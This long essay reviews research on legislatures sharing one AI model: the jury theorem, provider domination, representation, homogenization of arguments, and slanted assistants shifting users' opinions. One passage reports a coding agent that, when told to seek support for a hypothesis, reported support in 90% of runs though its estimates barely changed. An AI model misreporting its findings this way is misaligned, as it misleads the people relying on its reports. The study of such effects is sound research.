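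The example exaggerates the danger, partly because it fixes the assistant's accuracy at 80%. With 40 or more followers, the chamber gains if the assistant is right more than 98% of the time. Assistants may already reach that accuracy on some technical questions, such as whether a clause repeals an existing law, and they are improving quickly. Predicting what a tax change will do to employment is much harder, and an assistant may be more accurate than any individual member but still wrong fairly often.

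Second, real legislators are far from independent. They follow party whips, read the same newspapers and hear from the same lobbyists. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between any two voters' being right is *γ*, then *n* voters are equivalent to only about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 101 members are equivalent to about nine, and nine independent members who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time. That chamber would be right more often if it always followed the assistant, which is right 80% of the time.

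The strength of the argument depends on how independent members were before they used the assistant, and people may disagree about the right comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether AI models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would have expected. In a parliament where two disciplined parties vote as blocs, members have little independence to lose in floor votes. An assistant could do more damage earlier, in committees and party meetings, where members are still making up their minds.

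Third, members can take advice without copying it. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gave an example with a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Relying on the leader raises each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60%, but the two voters remain independent of each other. That exact balance is hard to achieve in a large group. But if 101 members relied on the leader to the same extent and otherwise erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% without a leader. When the leader is wrong, these members can only guess, so their majority still has an even chance of being right.

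*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer, offers some support. People who had AI help with their first 15 cases and none with the next 15 were right on 88% of the later cases, against 78% for people who never had AI. Their collective diagnoses were right 93% of the time, against 82%, and their remaining errors overlapped less. Even the 82% for people who never had AI was below the 87% that Condorcet's formula predicts for independent judges. The AI had apparently taught people something, but it doesn't teach a staffer who pastes its answer into a speech.

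It is harder to establish whether people outside experiments copy AI's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT was released. The crowd's forecasts then moved towards those that AI models later gave, but no more than they would have by getting closer to the truth. This is weak evidence that people don't copy AI's mistakes, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it took its "after" forecasts from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

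One assistant can also give different users different answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents test, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used data that 73 human teams had already analysed. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely changed. Two opposed offices could easily ask a question in opposite ways and each get the answer it wanted, so both would learn little even though their errors differed.

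Finally, many votes have no correct answer in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. How much to spend on hospitals depends partly on facts about hospitals and partly on what people owe one another. A legislator who votes for farmers over fishermen isn't obviously making a mistake, although some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers too. The theorem is of little use on such votes. A shared blind spot would still matter, because a chamber can't weigh the fishermen's interests if no office's assistant brings them up.

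### A supplier that could interfere

Even if the assistant is accurate and its provider has never tampered with it, philosophers in the republican tradition (which has nothing to do with the US party) would still see a problem. They define freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. They are still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked. If freedom just meant that nobody interferes with you, they would be largely free, and would become freer as they got better at keeping him in a good mood, which most people find absurd.

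Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that this is true even if the party with the power is benevolent. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies the definition to advertising and social media companies, whose algorithms shape what people see and think and whose users have few ways to hold the companies to account.

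The republican argument extends naturally to a legislature's assistant. A provider can alter the system prompt or release a retrained model overnight, and so change which arguments a staffer sees first and which requests the assistant refuses. On the republican view, it is bad for providers to have this power, whether or not they have used it. Like the slaves in the example, members might also start to humour the company. A committee whose staff can't do their work without the assistant may hesitate to regulate its provider, even if the provider never asks for anything.

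One reply is that software has no will of its own and so can't dominate anyone. Hamilton discusses a version of this argument from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated rules could reduce domination by removing officials' discretion, provided that the software doesn't simply transmit the will of its creators. A legislature can't assume that this condition holds, because a provider decides through post-training how its model should handle contested questions.

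The "with impunity" part of the analogy with the master looks weakest, because Congress can summon a provider's executives, cancel its contracts and pass laws against it. Hardly any other customer has so much power over a supplier. The argument fits better at lower levels of government, where a state senator with no staff or a town councillor has a monthly subscription and terms of service that nobody negotiated.

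Customers can also leave, and a provider has little power over an office that can switch to a competitor within days. Robert Taylor argued in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that competition restrains market power and, in the limit, eliminates it. That is nearly true for a single office choosing among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Switching is harder for a whole chamber. The House already depends on Microsoft for software and training, and any replacement would have to pass a slow security review. Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes elsewhere, and this kind probably grows as an institution builds more of its work around one product.

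Competition also has limits, even when switching is easy. Pettit compares freedom to a set of open doors with no doorkeeper who could close, jam or hide one with little penalty. If an assistant refuses to write a speech against gun control, the staffer notices the closed door and tries a competitor. But if it leaves out the best argument against gun control, the door is hidden, and a staffer who doesn't notice the omission has no reason to switch.

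Some critics of Pettit think that talk of domination is an obscure way of talking about the risk of interference. They would say that if a provider would lose a fortune by getting caught manipulating Congress, the risk is small and there is little left to worry about. Republican theorists answer that the two concerns lead to different remedies. Someone who worries only about the risk would look for the most trustworthy company, while a republican would try to make the company's character matter less by curbing its power or the chamber's dependence on it. In a contract, that could mean notice before the model changes, the right to read the system prompt and a second supplier ready to take over. Those terms are worth having even for a chamber that rejects the philosophy, since trustworthy companies can change owners.

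How much such terms would help depends on what makes power arbitrary. Some republican theorists think power isn't arbitrary if known and reliable rules constrain it. Others think the people subject to it must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but on her terms. A chamber that wrote its assistant's system prompt would be partly in Andrea's position, though it would still have had no say in the assistant's post-training.

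### Whose judgment the voters get

In 1774 the politician and writer Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". This is the trustee view of representation. On the rival delegate view, representatives should do what their constituents want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* presents the two as contradictory demands that any theory of representation must address.

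A member who lets an assistant decide fails as a trustee, because voters were promised the member's own judgment, and as a delegate, because the assistant isn't a constituent. Santa Clara University's *Representative Democracy Requires the Responsible Use of AI* describes an assemblyman who learned of an apparent gap in housing law from AI. He had AI write a bill to fill it and introduced the bill, though it was unclear whether the issue mattered to anyone in his district.

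That example is less damning than it looks, because legislators also get ideas for bills from newspapers, donors and chance conversations. If the assemblyman had checked that the gap was real and that closing it would help his constituents, it's hard to see what he would have done wrong. His mistake was not checking, and he could just as easily have made it with a lobbyist's idea.

Edmund Burke's theory also supports the objection less well than it first appears to. *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) points out that Burke thought of interests as objective, existing apart from the people who have them. If Bristol's interest is a fact, whoever is best at discovering such facts should identify it, and some day that could be a machine.

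The objection is stronger if it rests on answerability. Voters choose a person whose judgment they have had some chance to observe, and they can question that person and vote for somebody else next time. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator who has used AI to draft bills, told MLex that voters elect people because "they trust your judgment", and that lawmakers should be open about using the technology. A member who can't explain a vote without going back to the assistant gives voters no personal judgment to assess. Pitkin also thought that theorists should leave the conflict between delegate and trustee unresolved. If so, a representative has to decide repeatedly how far to go against the voters' wishes. An assistant can summarize their letters and predict what a bill would do, but voters elected the representative to make that choice.

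Members have used speechwriters for generations, and few people think this makes them frauds. The difference, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that "a speechwriter can be summoned or fired". A speechwriter also works for one side, knows the district and can explain why a paragraph is there. The same assistant is available to the member's opponent, and a provider the member has never met decided how it handles contested questions. In other ways, an assistant is easier to direct than a speechwriter. It will rewrite a paragraph thirty times, and it has no political ambitions. A member with a clear view could get a speech closer to that view from an assistant than from an ambitious young speechwriter.

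Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Transformer that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them, but also that senior staff and then the members themselves vet the first drafts. He seems right that responsibility lies with the people who do the vetting. If they actually vet the drafts, it matters little who or what wrote them. But an office loses those checks if an intern, a legislative director and a member used to read each bill, and now a member just glances at an assistant's text.

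Colleagues don't necessarily make up for this. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, submitted a bill drafted by ChatGPT to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after it became law, Unbias the News reported. The unanimous vote doesn't show that anyone examined the bill closely. Still, Rosário had chosen the problem, and the other councillors presumably read the bill and liked it, so each of them could answer for the vote.

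### Sources that legislators already share

The best general reply to all of these objections is that legislators have always shared sources. Party leaders tell them how to vote and what to say about it. Lobbyists and advocacy groups give them model bills, which a sympathetic member can introduce with a few names changed. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that US state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Members in dozens of capitols were introducing the same text long before they could use chatbots to write bills.

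This precedent shows that copied text isn't new, but it hardly shows that copying is harmless, since many people regard model bills as a scandal. Unlike a shared assistant, a model bill comes from a group with a known interest, and members who oppose that interest can get help from somebody else. Similarly, a party line makes the members of one party sound alike, but the parties still disagree because the other has its own line and every reason to attack the first.

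Parliamentary research services are a closer precedent, because opposed parties do share them. Republicans and Democrats both rely on the Congressional Research Service, and most people think Congress is better for it. But the service works only for Congress. Everyone who reads one of its reports sees the same text, so a member who knows the subject can point out a mistake and the service can correct it for all of them. An assistant answers each office privately and in different words each time. If it gives two hundred offices the same wrong figure, there may be no single document to correct.

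Debate is supposed to catch what individual offices miss. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, has defended democracy by arguing that many people who think differently can reason better together than a few clever ones. Members share what they know and how they see the problem, so they have the most to gain when they start with different information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups whose members already think alike gain little from deliberating. If every member prepares with the same assistant, their notes may already contain much of what they could have told one another.

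Shared errors would do the most harm between government and opposition. If the sponsor's office and the critic's office each miss one flaw in five, they can catch each other's mistakes only when they miss different flaws. This could still happen if both use the same assistant, because it might raise objections when asked to attack a bill that it didn't raise when asked to write one. But if it gives everyone the same few objections, the opposition will spend the debate on points that the sponsor's office has already prepared for.

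## Whether assistants make political arguments more alike

People who worry about shared blind spots assume that users of the same assistant come to make more similar arguments. Researchers call this loss of variety in a group's texts, arguments or judgments *homogenization*. They have looked for it in essays, petitions, forum posts and metaphors about time, but apparently nobody has yet measured it in a legislature.

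Assistants could make members more alike in their phrasing, their arguments or their positions. Shared phrasing is mostly an irritation, since members could all open their speeches with the same phrase and still disagree about everything. Debate narrows when members on each side all give the same few reasons, or when members drift towards the same position.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety in a model's answers is good or bad depends on the task. Two offices that ask whether a clause repeals an existing law should get the same answer, but if they ask for reasons to oppose the clause, they would do better to get different ones.

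### Speeches that sound the same

Some legislators have noticed phrases they associate with ChatGPT. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, complained in the House of Commons about Labour members' "ChatGPT generated press releases", according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*. One giveaway was the American-sounding phrase "I rise to speak". Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" by listening for the same opening in colleagues' speeches.

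Nature Asia reported that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied this kind of similarity in more than 880,000 texts, including political speeches, and had three older models rewrite thousands of texts. The rewritten texts kept their core content, but variation in the writing's complexity fell by 21–50%, according to the abstract in The Living Library. So an office that works out its own argument and asks an assistant to polish it will probably keep the argument but lose some of its voice.

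The detector that Suvanto and colleagues built for Swedish motions also relies on wording. It can estimate how many of the motions a chatbot helped to write, but it can't show whether those motions argue for the same things.

### Essays on the same question

The most direct evidence about arguments comes from models writing alone. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same contested questions.

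The human essays came from two publications. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, asked several invited writers the same question, and each answered in about 350 words. The team used 195 of these debates, with 1,039 essays. The Boston Review runs forums in which invited writers reply to a lead essay, typically in about 1,150 words, and the team used 61 of them, with 448 replies. The team left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models were trained on later news than the writers had available.

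Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, then wrote 23,381 essays under three kinds of instructions. In the simplest, a model saw only the question and wrote one essay at a time. In the second, the researchers asked it for a set of essays at once, as different from one another as possible. In the third, they gave it a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view.

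Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced every essay to a main argument and a list of supporting ones. It then rated how much each pair of arguments from the same debate overlapped. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of main arguments, and the model's ratings matched each researcher's labels 93% of the time on whether a pair substantially overlapped.

An argument counts as unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. Bigger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated a "unique rate", the share of arguments that would be unique if they drew the same number from each group. For main arguments, that number was at most five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. If one of them is among five writers drawn at random, the other is also drawn half the time, so each counts as half unique.

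| Unique rate | People | Models given only the question | Models asked for variety | Models given a writer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82%, depending on the model | – |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% | – | – |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% | – | – |

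In the New York Times debates, about two-thirds of people's main arguments were unique, compared with about one in thirty of the models'. Of the models' arguments, 77% substantially overlapped with an argument that at least one person made in the same debate. But models from rival companies repeatedly made the same argument in debates where people made many different ones.

The 3.4% figure probably overstates the gap. The team chose one representative argument from each model's several essays, which hides any variety among a model's own answers. Two offices that ask the same assistant the same question might therefore see a little more variety than 3.4% implies. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 62-percentage-point difference.

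Memorization doesn't seem to explain the difference between people and models either. The models may have seen the older debates in training, so the team looked separately at six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some of which were too recent for three of the models to have trained on. In those six forums, the unique rate was 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models given only the question.

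On questions with two clear sides, the models also took a strong position less often than people did (63.4% of essays versus 76.1%). They supported the proposition somewhat more often (56.1% versus 49.7%) and opposed it less often. These differences are much smaller than the differences in arguments, and they matter less to a legislator who has already chosen a side. A model labelled the stances, and its labels matched a human's on only 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

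### Are Americans too clean?

One of the New York Times debates asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, and nine people answered. Two of them argued, roughly, that Americans should keep the habits that prevent disease and stop anxiously trying to keep everything sterile. All five models made that argument.

The other human writers made different arguments. One wanted better education about hand washing and stricter enforcement, to save lives. Another traced the obsession to the nineteenth century and blamed advertisers for keeping it alive. A third pointed out that people in different societies mean different things by hygiene, and so misunderstand each other. A fourth described religious purification as a search for the sacred, and a fifth argued that trying to control suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting mess.

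When the researchers asked for variety, all five models made the cautious argument again. Four also made the argument for hand washing, and four made the one about advertisers. Only one model made each of the other three arguments. One model added an argument that no person had made, that Americans are dangerously inconsistent because their hygiene changes between home and public places.

A committee writing a public health bill would want to hear that hygiene means different things to different communities, but four of the five models left that out even when asked for as much variety as possible. The committee might also want the new argument about public places, but it wouldn't need the essay on suburban mess. Some arguments are rare because they are bad, and Kim and colleagues measured the variety of the arguments but not their quality.

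### What asking for variety recovers

Across all the New York Times debates, asking for variety made the assistants' main arguments much more varied by one measure, the unique rate. Gemini's rate reached 82%, higher than people's, and DeepSeek's was about the same as people's. Claude reached 58%, MiniMax 53% and GPT 45%.

It helped less with finding the arguments that people had made. A typical model found only about half of them, and between 40% and 52% of the arguments each model offered matched nothing that any of the invited writers had said. Even together, the five models found only 68% of the arguments that just one person had made, compared with 98% of those that several people shared. In a legislature, an argument that only one member makes may come from that member's district.

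Another limitation of the test is that each model wrote its varied essays in one go, so it could avoid repeating itself, whereas offices in a legislature ask separately. If forty offices each request ten different arguments against a bill, each may get a varied list, but the forty lists could easily be much the same. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models added the same two arguments, which suggests this could happen.

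Providers may be training this sameness into their models. In post-training, they often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models on pairs of essays and found that they gave the higher score to the essay with the more common argument in about two-thirds to three-quarters of debates. Those scores could be deserved, since common arguments may be common because they persuade people. But training on them will still produce a model that leaves out unusual arguments in favour of popular ones.

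### When the writer has already picked a side

A member usually knows which side to take before a staffer opens the assistant, so the condition in which models received a writer's position is the closest to how legislators work. Because the person supplies the main arguments in that condition, a model can make only the support for them more alike.

The researchers tested this on the 16 debates in the New York Times set in which at least three people shared a main argument and all five models had also written essays defending it. Of the people's supporting arguments, 41.0% were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of different writers, the rate averaged 18.4%, and the most varied model reached 22.2%. The rate was only 6.8% when different models wrote on behalf of the same writer.

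People and models also supported their arguments differently. People mentioned Hurricane Sandy, or argued for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. Models wrote that "research indicates" something, or that crime laboratories should be independent of the police. General claims overlap more easily than specific ones, so the models' vagueness partly explains why their arguments were so similar. Speeches about "long-term resilience" will match each other even if the speakers meant different things by it.

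This is probably the study's most worrying result for legislatures. Twenty members of one party who speak for the same bill can each offer a different reason or a case from their own constituencies. If they all give the assistant little more than a position, they may well get the same few general reasons back.

Still, the 41% figure comes from people editors had invited, presumably in part because they would have different things to say. Many were specialists, and none had a party whip. Nobody knows what the unique rate was in any chamber before chatbots, but legislators already read out party briefs and introduce copied bills. If the twenty members would otherwise have read from the same talking points, an assistant with a unique rate of 18% could make their speeches more varied.

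The experiment also gave the models very little information. A staffer can paste in letters from constituents or the closure date of a local cannery, and the assistant will probably use them. Staff may also rewrite the draft. The experiment therefore shows what an assistant writes for someone who gives it only a position. Some offices do this when they are short of time, particularly those with no staff.

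### Metaphors about time

The best-known claim that models all give similar answers came a little earlier and had less to do with politics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer, most of them for creative writing, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models overwhelmingly answered that time is a river. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same nine-word motto.

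The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts score close to 1 if their lists nearly match and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2.

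In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* that those random pairs answered different requests. An answer about a new religion has little in common with one about oxygen in the air. The paper proposed a stricter comparison, between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent hivemind was therefore the similarity between any two answers to the same question.

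Some of the effect remained, since pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the claim that the answers formed two clusters, the river and the weaver, because the weaver was only one of many minor themes. But the river was still common. When they sorted the metaphors by what they compared time to, without using the embedding, a river appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set from the original study.

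There is no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so today if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer in a small pilot, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from AI.

They also found that rewording the request helped. Telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, for example, made the answers considerably more varied on the embedding measures. Among answers that a model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the model was unable to sort twice as many answers as before. Kim and colleagues found something similar with arguments. Asking for variety produced plenty of variety but recovered little of what people had said.

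*Argument Collapse* gives a legislature stronger evidence because it includes a human baseline, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacks, and counts arguments instead of measuring distances between texts. Together, the two papers make a good case that models on their own produce a narrower range of responses than a varied group of people would, but they don't show how models affect the people who use them.

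### People who write with an assistant

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Padmakumar and He (2024) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic model, and with a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model varied less than those written with the basic model. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) reports that when Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave writers story ideas from AI, readers rated the individual stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more.

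The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from the petition site Change.org. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay as a natural experiment, comparing changes in petitions in the first three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks. If petitions in all four countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, as they had before, the difference is the effect of the tool.

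The setting is unusually close to a chamber with a single assistant, since everyone who used the tool got the same model and hidden instructions. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had access. The average similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a starting level of 0.240. Pairs in which AI wrote both petitions were probably not much more than a quarter of all pairs, so if the tool made only those pairs more alike, its effect on them was much larger than the average increase.

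The tool also made petitions longer, with the typical one growing from 110 words to about 164. Petitions used verbs like "stop" and "let" less, and verbs like "implement" and "establish" more. Independent raters judged the petitions better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a single comment. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have improved the style but not the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have promoted a petition less eagerly when they hadn't really written it.

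The weak point of the homogenization argument is the researchers' measurements. People still chose their own causes, and the embedding score mixes wording, structure and content. Titles did become less specific, which fits *Argument Collapse*, where models gave general, interchangeable reasons. But much of the increase in similarity could come from shared phrasing, which wouldn't narrow a debate.

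Text length can also distort measures of how alike texts are. In August 2026, Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had started to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives hadn't. He withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026), because his original measure rated longer texts as more alike whatever they contained. Conservatives' comments on one forum had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them look increasingly varied. When the comments stopped shrinking, it looked as if ChatGPT had reversed the trend.

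Liu then used all six million comments, comparing only those of similar length, and the effect disappeared. ChatGPT's release date no longer stood out from more than two thousand other possible dates. The left and right had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Petitions became 50% longer over the period in which Corpus and colleagues recorded a 23% rise in similarity, so some of that rise may come from length. They used a different embedding, and Liu found that better embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Reddit result is also evidence against homogenization, though not very strong. It covers millions of comments containing real political arguments, but the forums had no built-in assistant, and nobody knows how many commenters used one.

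### Agents that don't converge

The clearest evidence that AI doesn't always reduce variety comes from the study in which Alizadeh and colleagues gave two AI agents the same immigration data as human research teams. No person guided the agents while they worked, so the study is again evidence about AI working alone.

To compare methods, the researchers listed 174 choices an analyst could make, such as which countries to include and which statistical technique to use. They took pairs of analyses and divided the number of choices both had made by the number that either had made. The typical result was about 0.45 for pairs of human analyses and for pairs by Anthropic's Claude Code, although Claude Code ran far more analyses. On this measure at least, one model's repeated analyses of the same question were as varied as those of twenty teams of social scientists.

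OpenAI's Codex did worse than the headline finding suggests. It produced about 18 analyses per run, close to the human teams' 16, but its analyses had a typical overlap of 0.70. Codex and Claude Code also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled people (0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code).

Both agents drew on a narrower range of countries than the human teams did, and the choice of countries matters a good deal. Half of Claude Code's runs included an analysis limited to the 13 countries used in an earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's did. If a parliament's offices all commissioned such research from agents, they might get many different statistical techniques applied to the same few countries, and little evidence about countries such as Poland.

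It is unclear why these agents produced varied work when the essay writers didn't. Good statistical practice calls for trying many methods, and models have presumably learned that from thousands of papers. An opinion essay makes one case, and a model asked for one case tends to give the most likely one. If so, assistants may reduce variety more in speeches than in research, but this is a guess from two very different studies.

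### The test nobody has run

No study has yet compared the same offices before and after their chamber adopted an assistant. The House of Representatives would be a good place for one, because some of its offices took up Copilot early and others waited. If the House released the list of offices and dates, researchers could compare the two groups, much as Corpus and colleagues compared America with Australia. A similar comparison might work in Westminster, where a pilot scheme gave Copilot to some MPs, according to PoliticsHome.

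Offices eager to use Copilot differ from reluctant ones in other ways, so the change over time in how closely each office's arguments resemble those of others would matter more than the level of resemblance. Offices without Copilot may also use ChatGPT privately, which would hide some of the effect. For a baseline unaffected by ChatGPT, the researchers would need data from before its release in November 2022. They could keep the subject roughly constant by choosing a recurring debate, such as the one on the annual defence bill.

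Researchers should also count arguments, as Kim and colleagues did, rather than rely on an embedding score. For the same number of speakers, they could count how many different reasons members gave for and against, and how many of those reasons only one member gave. Counting separately for each party would keep party briefs from confusing the result. Comparing speeches and amendments of similar length would avoid Liu's mistake, and repeating the analysis with hundreds of arbitrary dates in place of the real adoption date would show whether the change at adoption was unusual. Changes in position would be harder to detect because whips decide so many votes, but free votes and amendments that members file against their own party's line might reveal some.

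Critics of legislators using the same assistant would have a strong case if offices that adopted it began making fewer distinct arguments while other offices did not, especially if the lost arguments were ones that only one member used to make. The case would be stronger still if government and opposition members began raising the same objections to the same clauses.

Supporters of the assistants could cite a study that found no change in the variety of arguments, provided it was large enough to detect a worrying fall. Their case would be stronger if variety increased, with members who used to read out the party's brief now making their own arguments. It would also help their case if only the phrasing became more alike.

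Assistants could easily have a mixed effect. Each speech might become more ordinary, while more members, particularly those without staff, might find the time to give one. The chamber would then hear more different arguments in total but fewer per hour of debate. The two sides of this dispute would have to decide which of those measures they disagree about.

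## Whether an assistant's slant reaches its user

If a chamber's assistant has a political slant, the arguments the chamber hears could all tilt towards one side, even if they are as varied as before. Researchers who test models for slant often find a mild one, usually to the left. The slant does little harm if staff correct the drafts and keep their own opinions. But an office may send out a slanted draft almost unchanged, and people who work with a slanted assistant may come to agree with it. Experimenters have studied both possibilities, mostly with members of the public who took part online for a small payment.

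### Drafts that writers barely change

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph expressing their views. One of three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, then wrote its own version of the paragraph from the person's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the person could edit that version until it reflected their opinion.

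They edited it only 23% of the time, and usually changed just a few words. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Laziness can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

Readers got a different impression of those opinions from the AI versions. About 10,000 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, which may not suit a member whose constituents' hospital has just closed. The shifts were in the same direction for all three models on nearly every measure. They were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from, so it is safer for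 an office to write its own draft and ask the model to polish it than to give the model only a position.

The models apparently made both supporters and opponents of a proposition sound more extreme, which isn't the same as making them lean left or right. Still, most writers told the researchers that they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, and then let it happen. People who miss a distortion they dislike would probably miss a mild political slant too.

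The exaggeration could cause trouble in a legislature even if the assistant has no slant. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained about 3. Whips and opponents look for signs of doubt to find members who might change their minds, and they will find fewer if every statement sounds confident.

Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position made no reliable difference. Generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's predicted position cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of writers who preferred the AI version then fell from 59% to 49%, so a provider that wants satisfied customers has little reason to offer this method. The drop seems to be partly because the more faithful drafts also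 made the writers sound less clear and confident.

Members may not want the distortion removed, because it may make their writing more persuasive. In a further experiment with almost 8,000 readers, AI paragraphs changed their opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones did. The whole advantage came from the paragraphs in which AI most distorted readers' impression of the writer.

### Writing alongside a slanted assistant

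The best-known experiment on slant itself is dated, since it used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw a suggested continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model favour social media for half of this group and criticize it for the other half.

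People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical model had similar effects in the other direction. The slant moved what people wrote by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect, and what they said they believed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

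Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the model said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those who agreed with it. This is a problem for a party whose views match the assistant's, because its staff are the least likely to notice a slant.

The slant affected the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as the posts of people who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, so haste may not be the cause. It is a plausible one, though, and legislative staff are often in a hurry.

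A newer study from the same Cornell group tested more than 2,500 people on harder topics, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward it. So a staffer who deletes every slanted sentence may still come away with a different opinion and express it in a briefing that contains no AI text.

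### Asking a slanted assistant for advice

Aides also ask assistants to explain unfamiliar subjects and comment on plans. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a similar use with 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. The participants used GPT-3.5, another old model, which had been given hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

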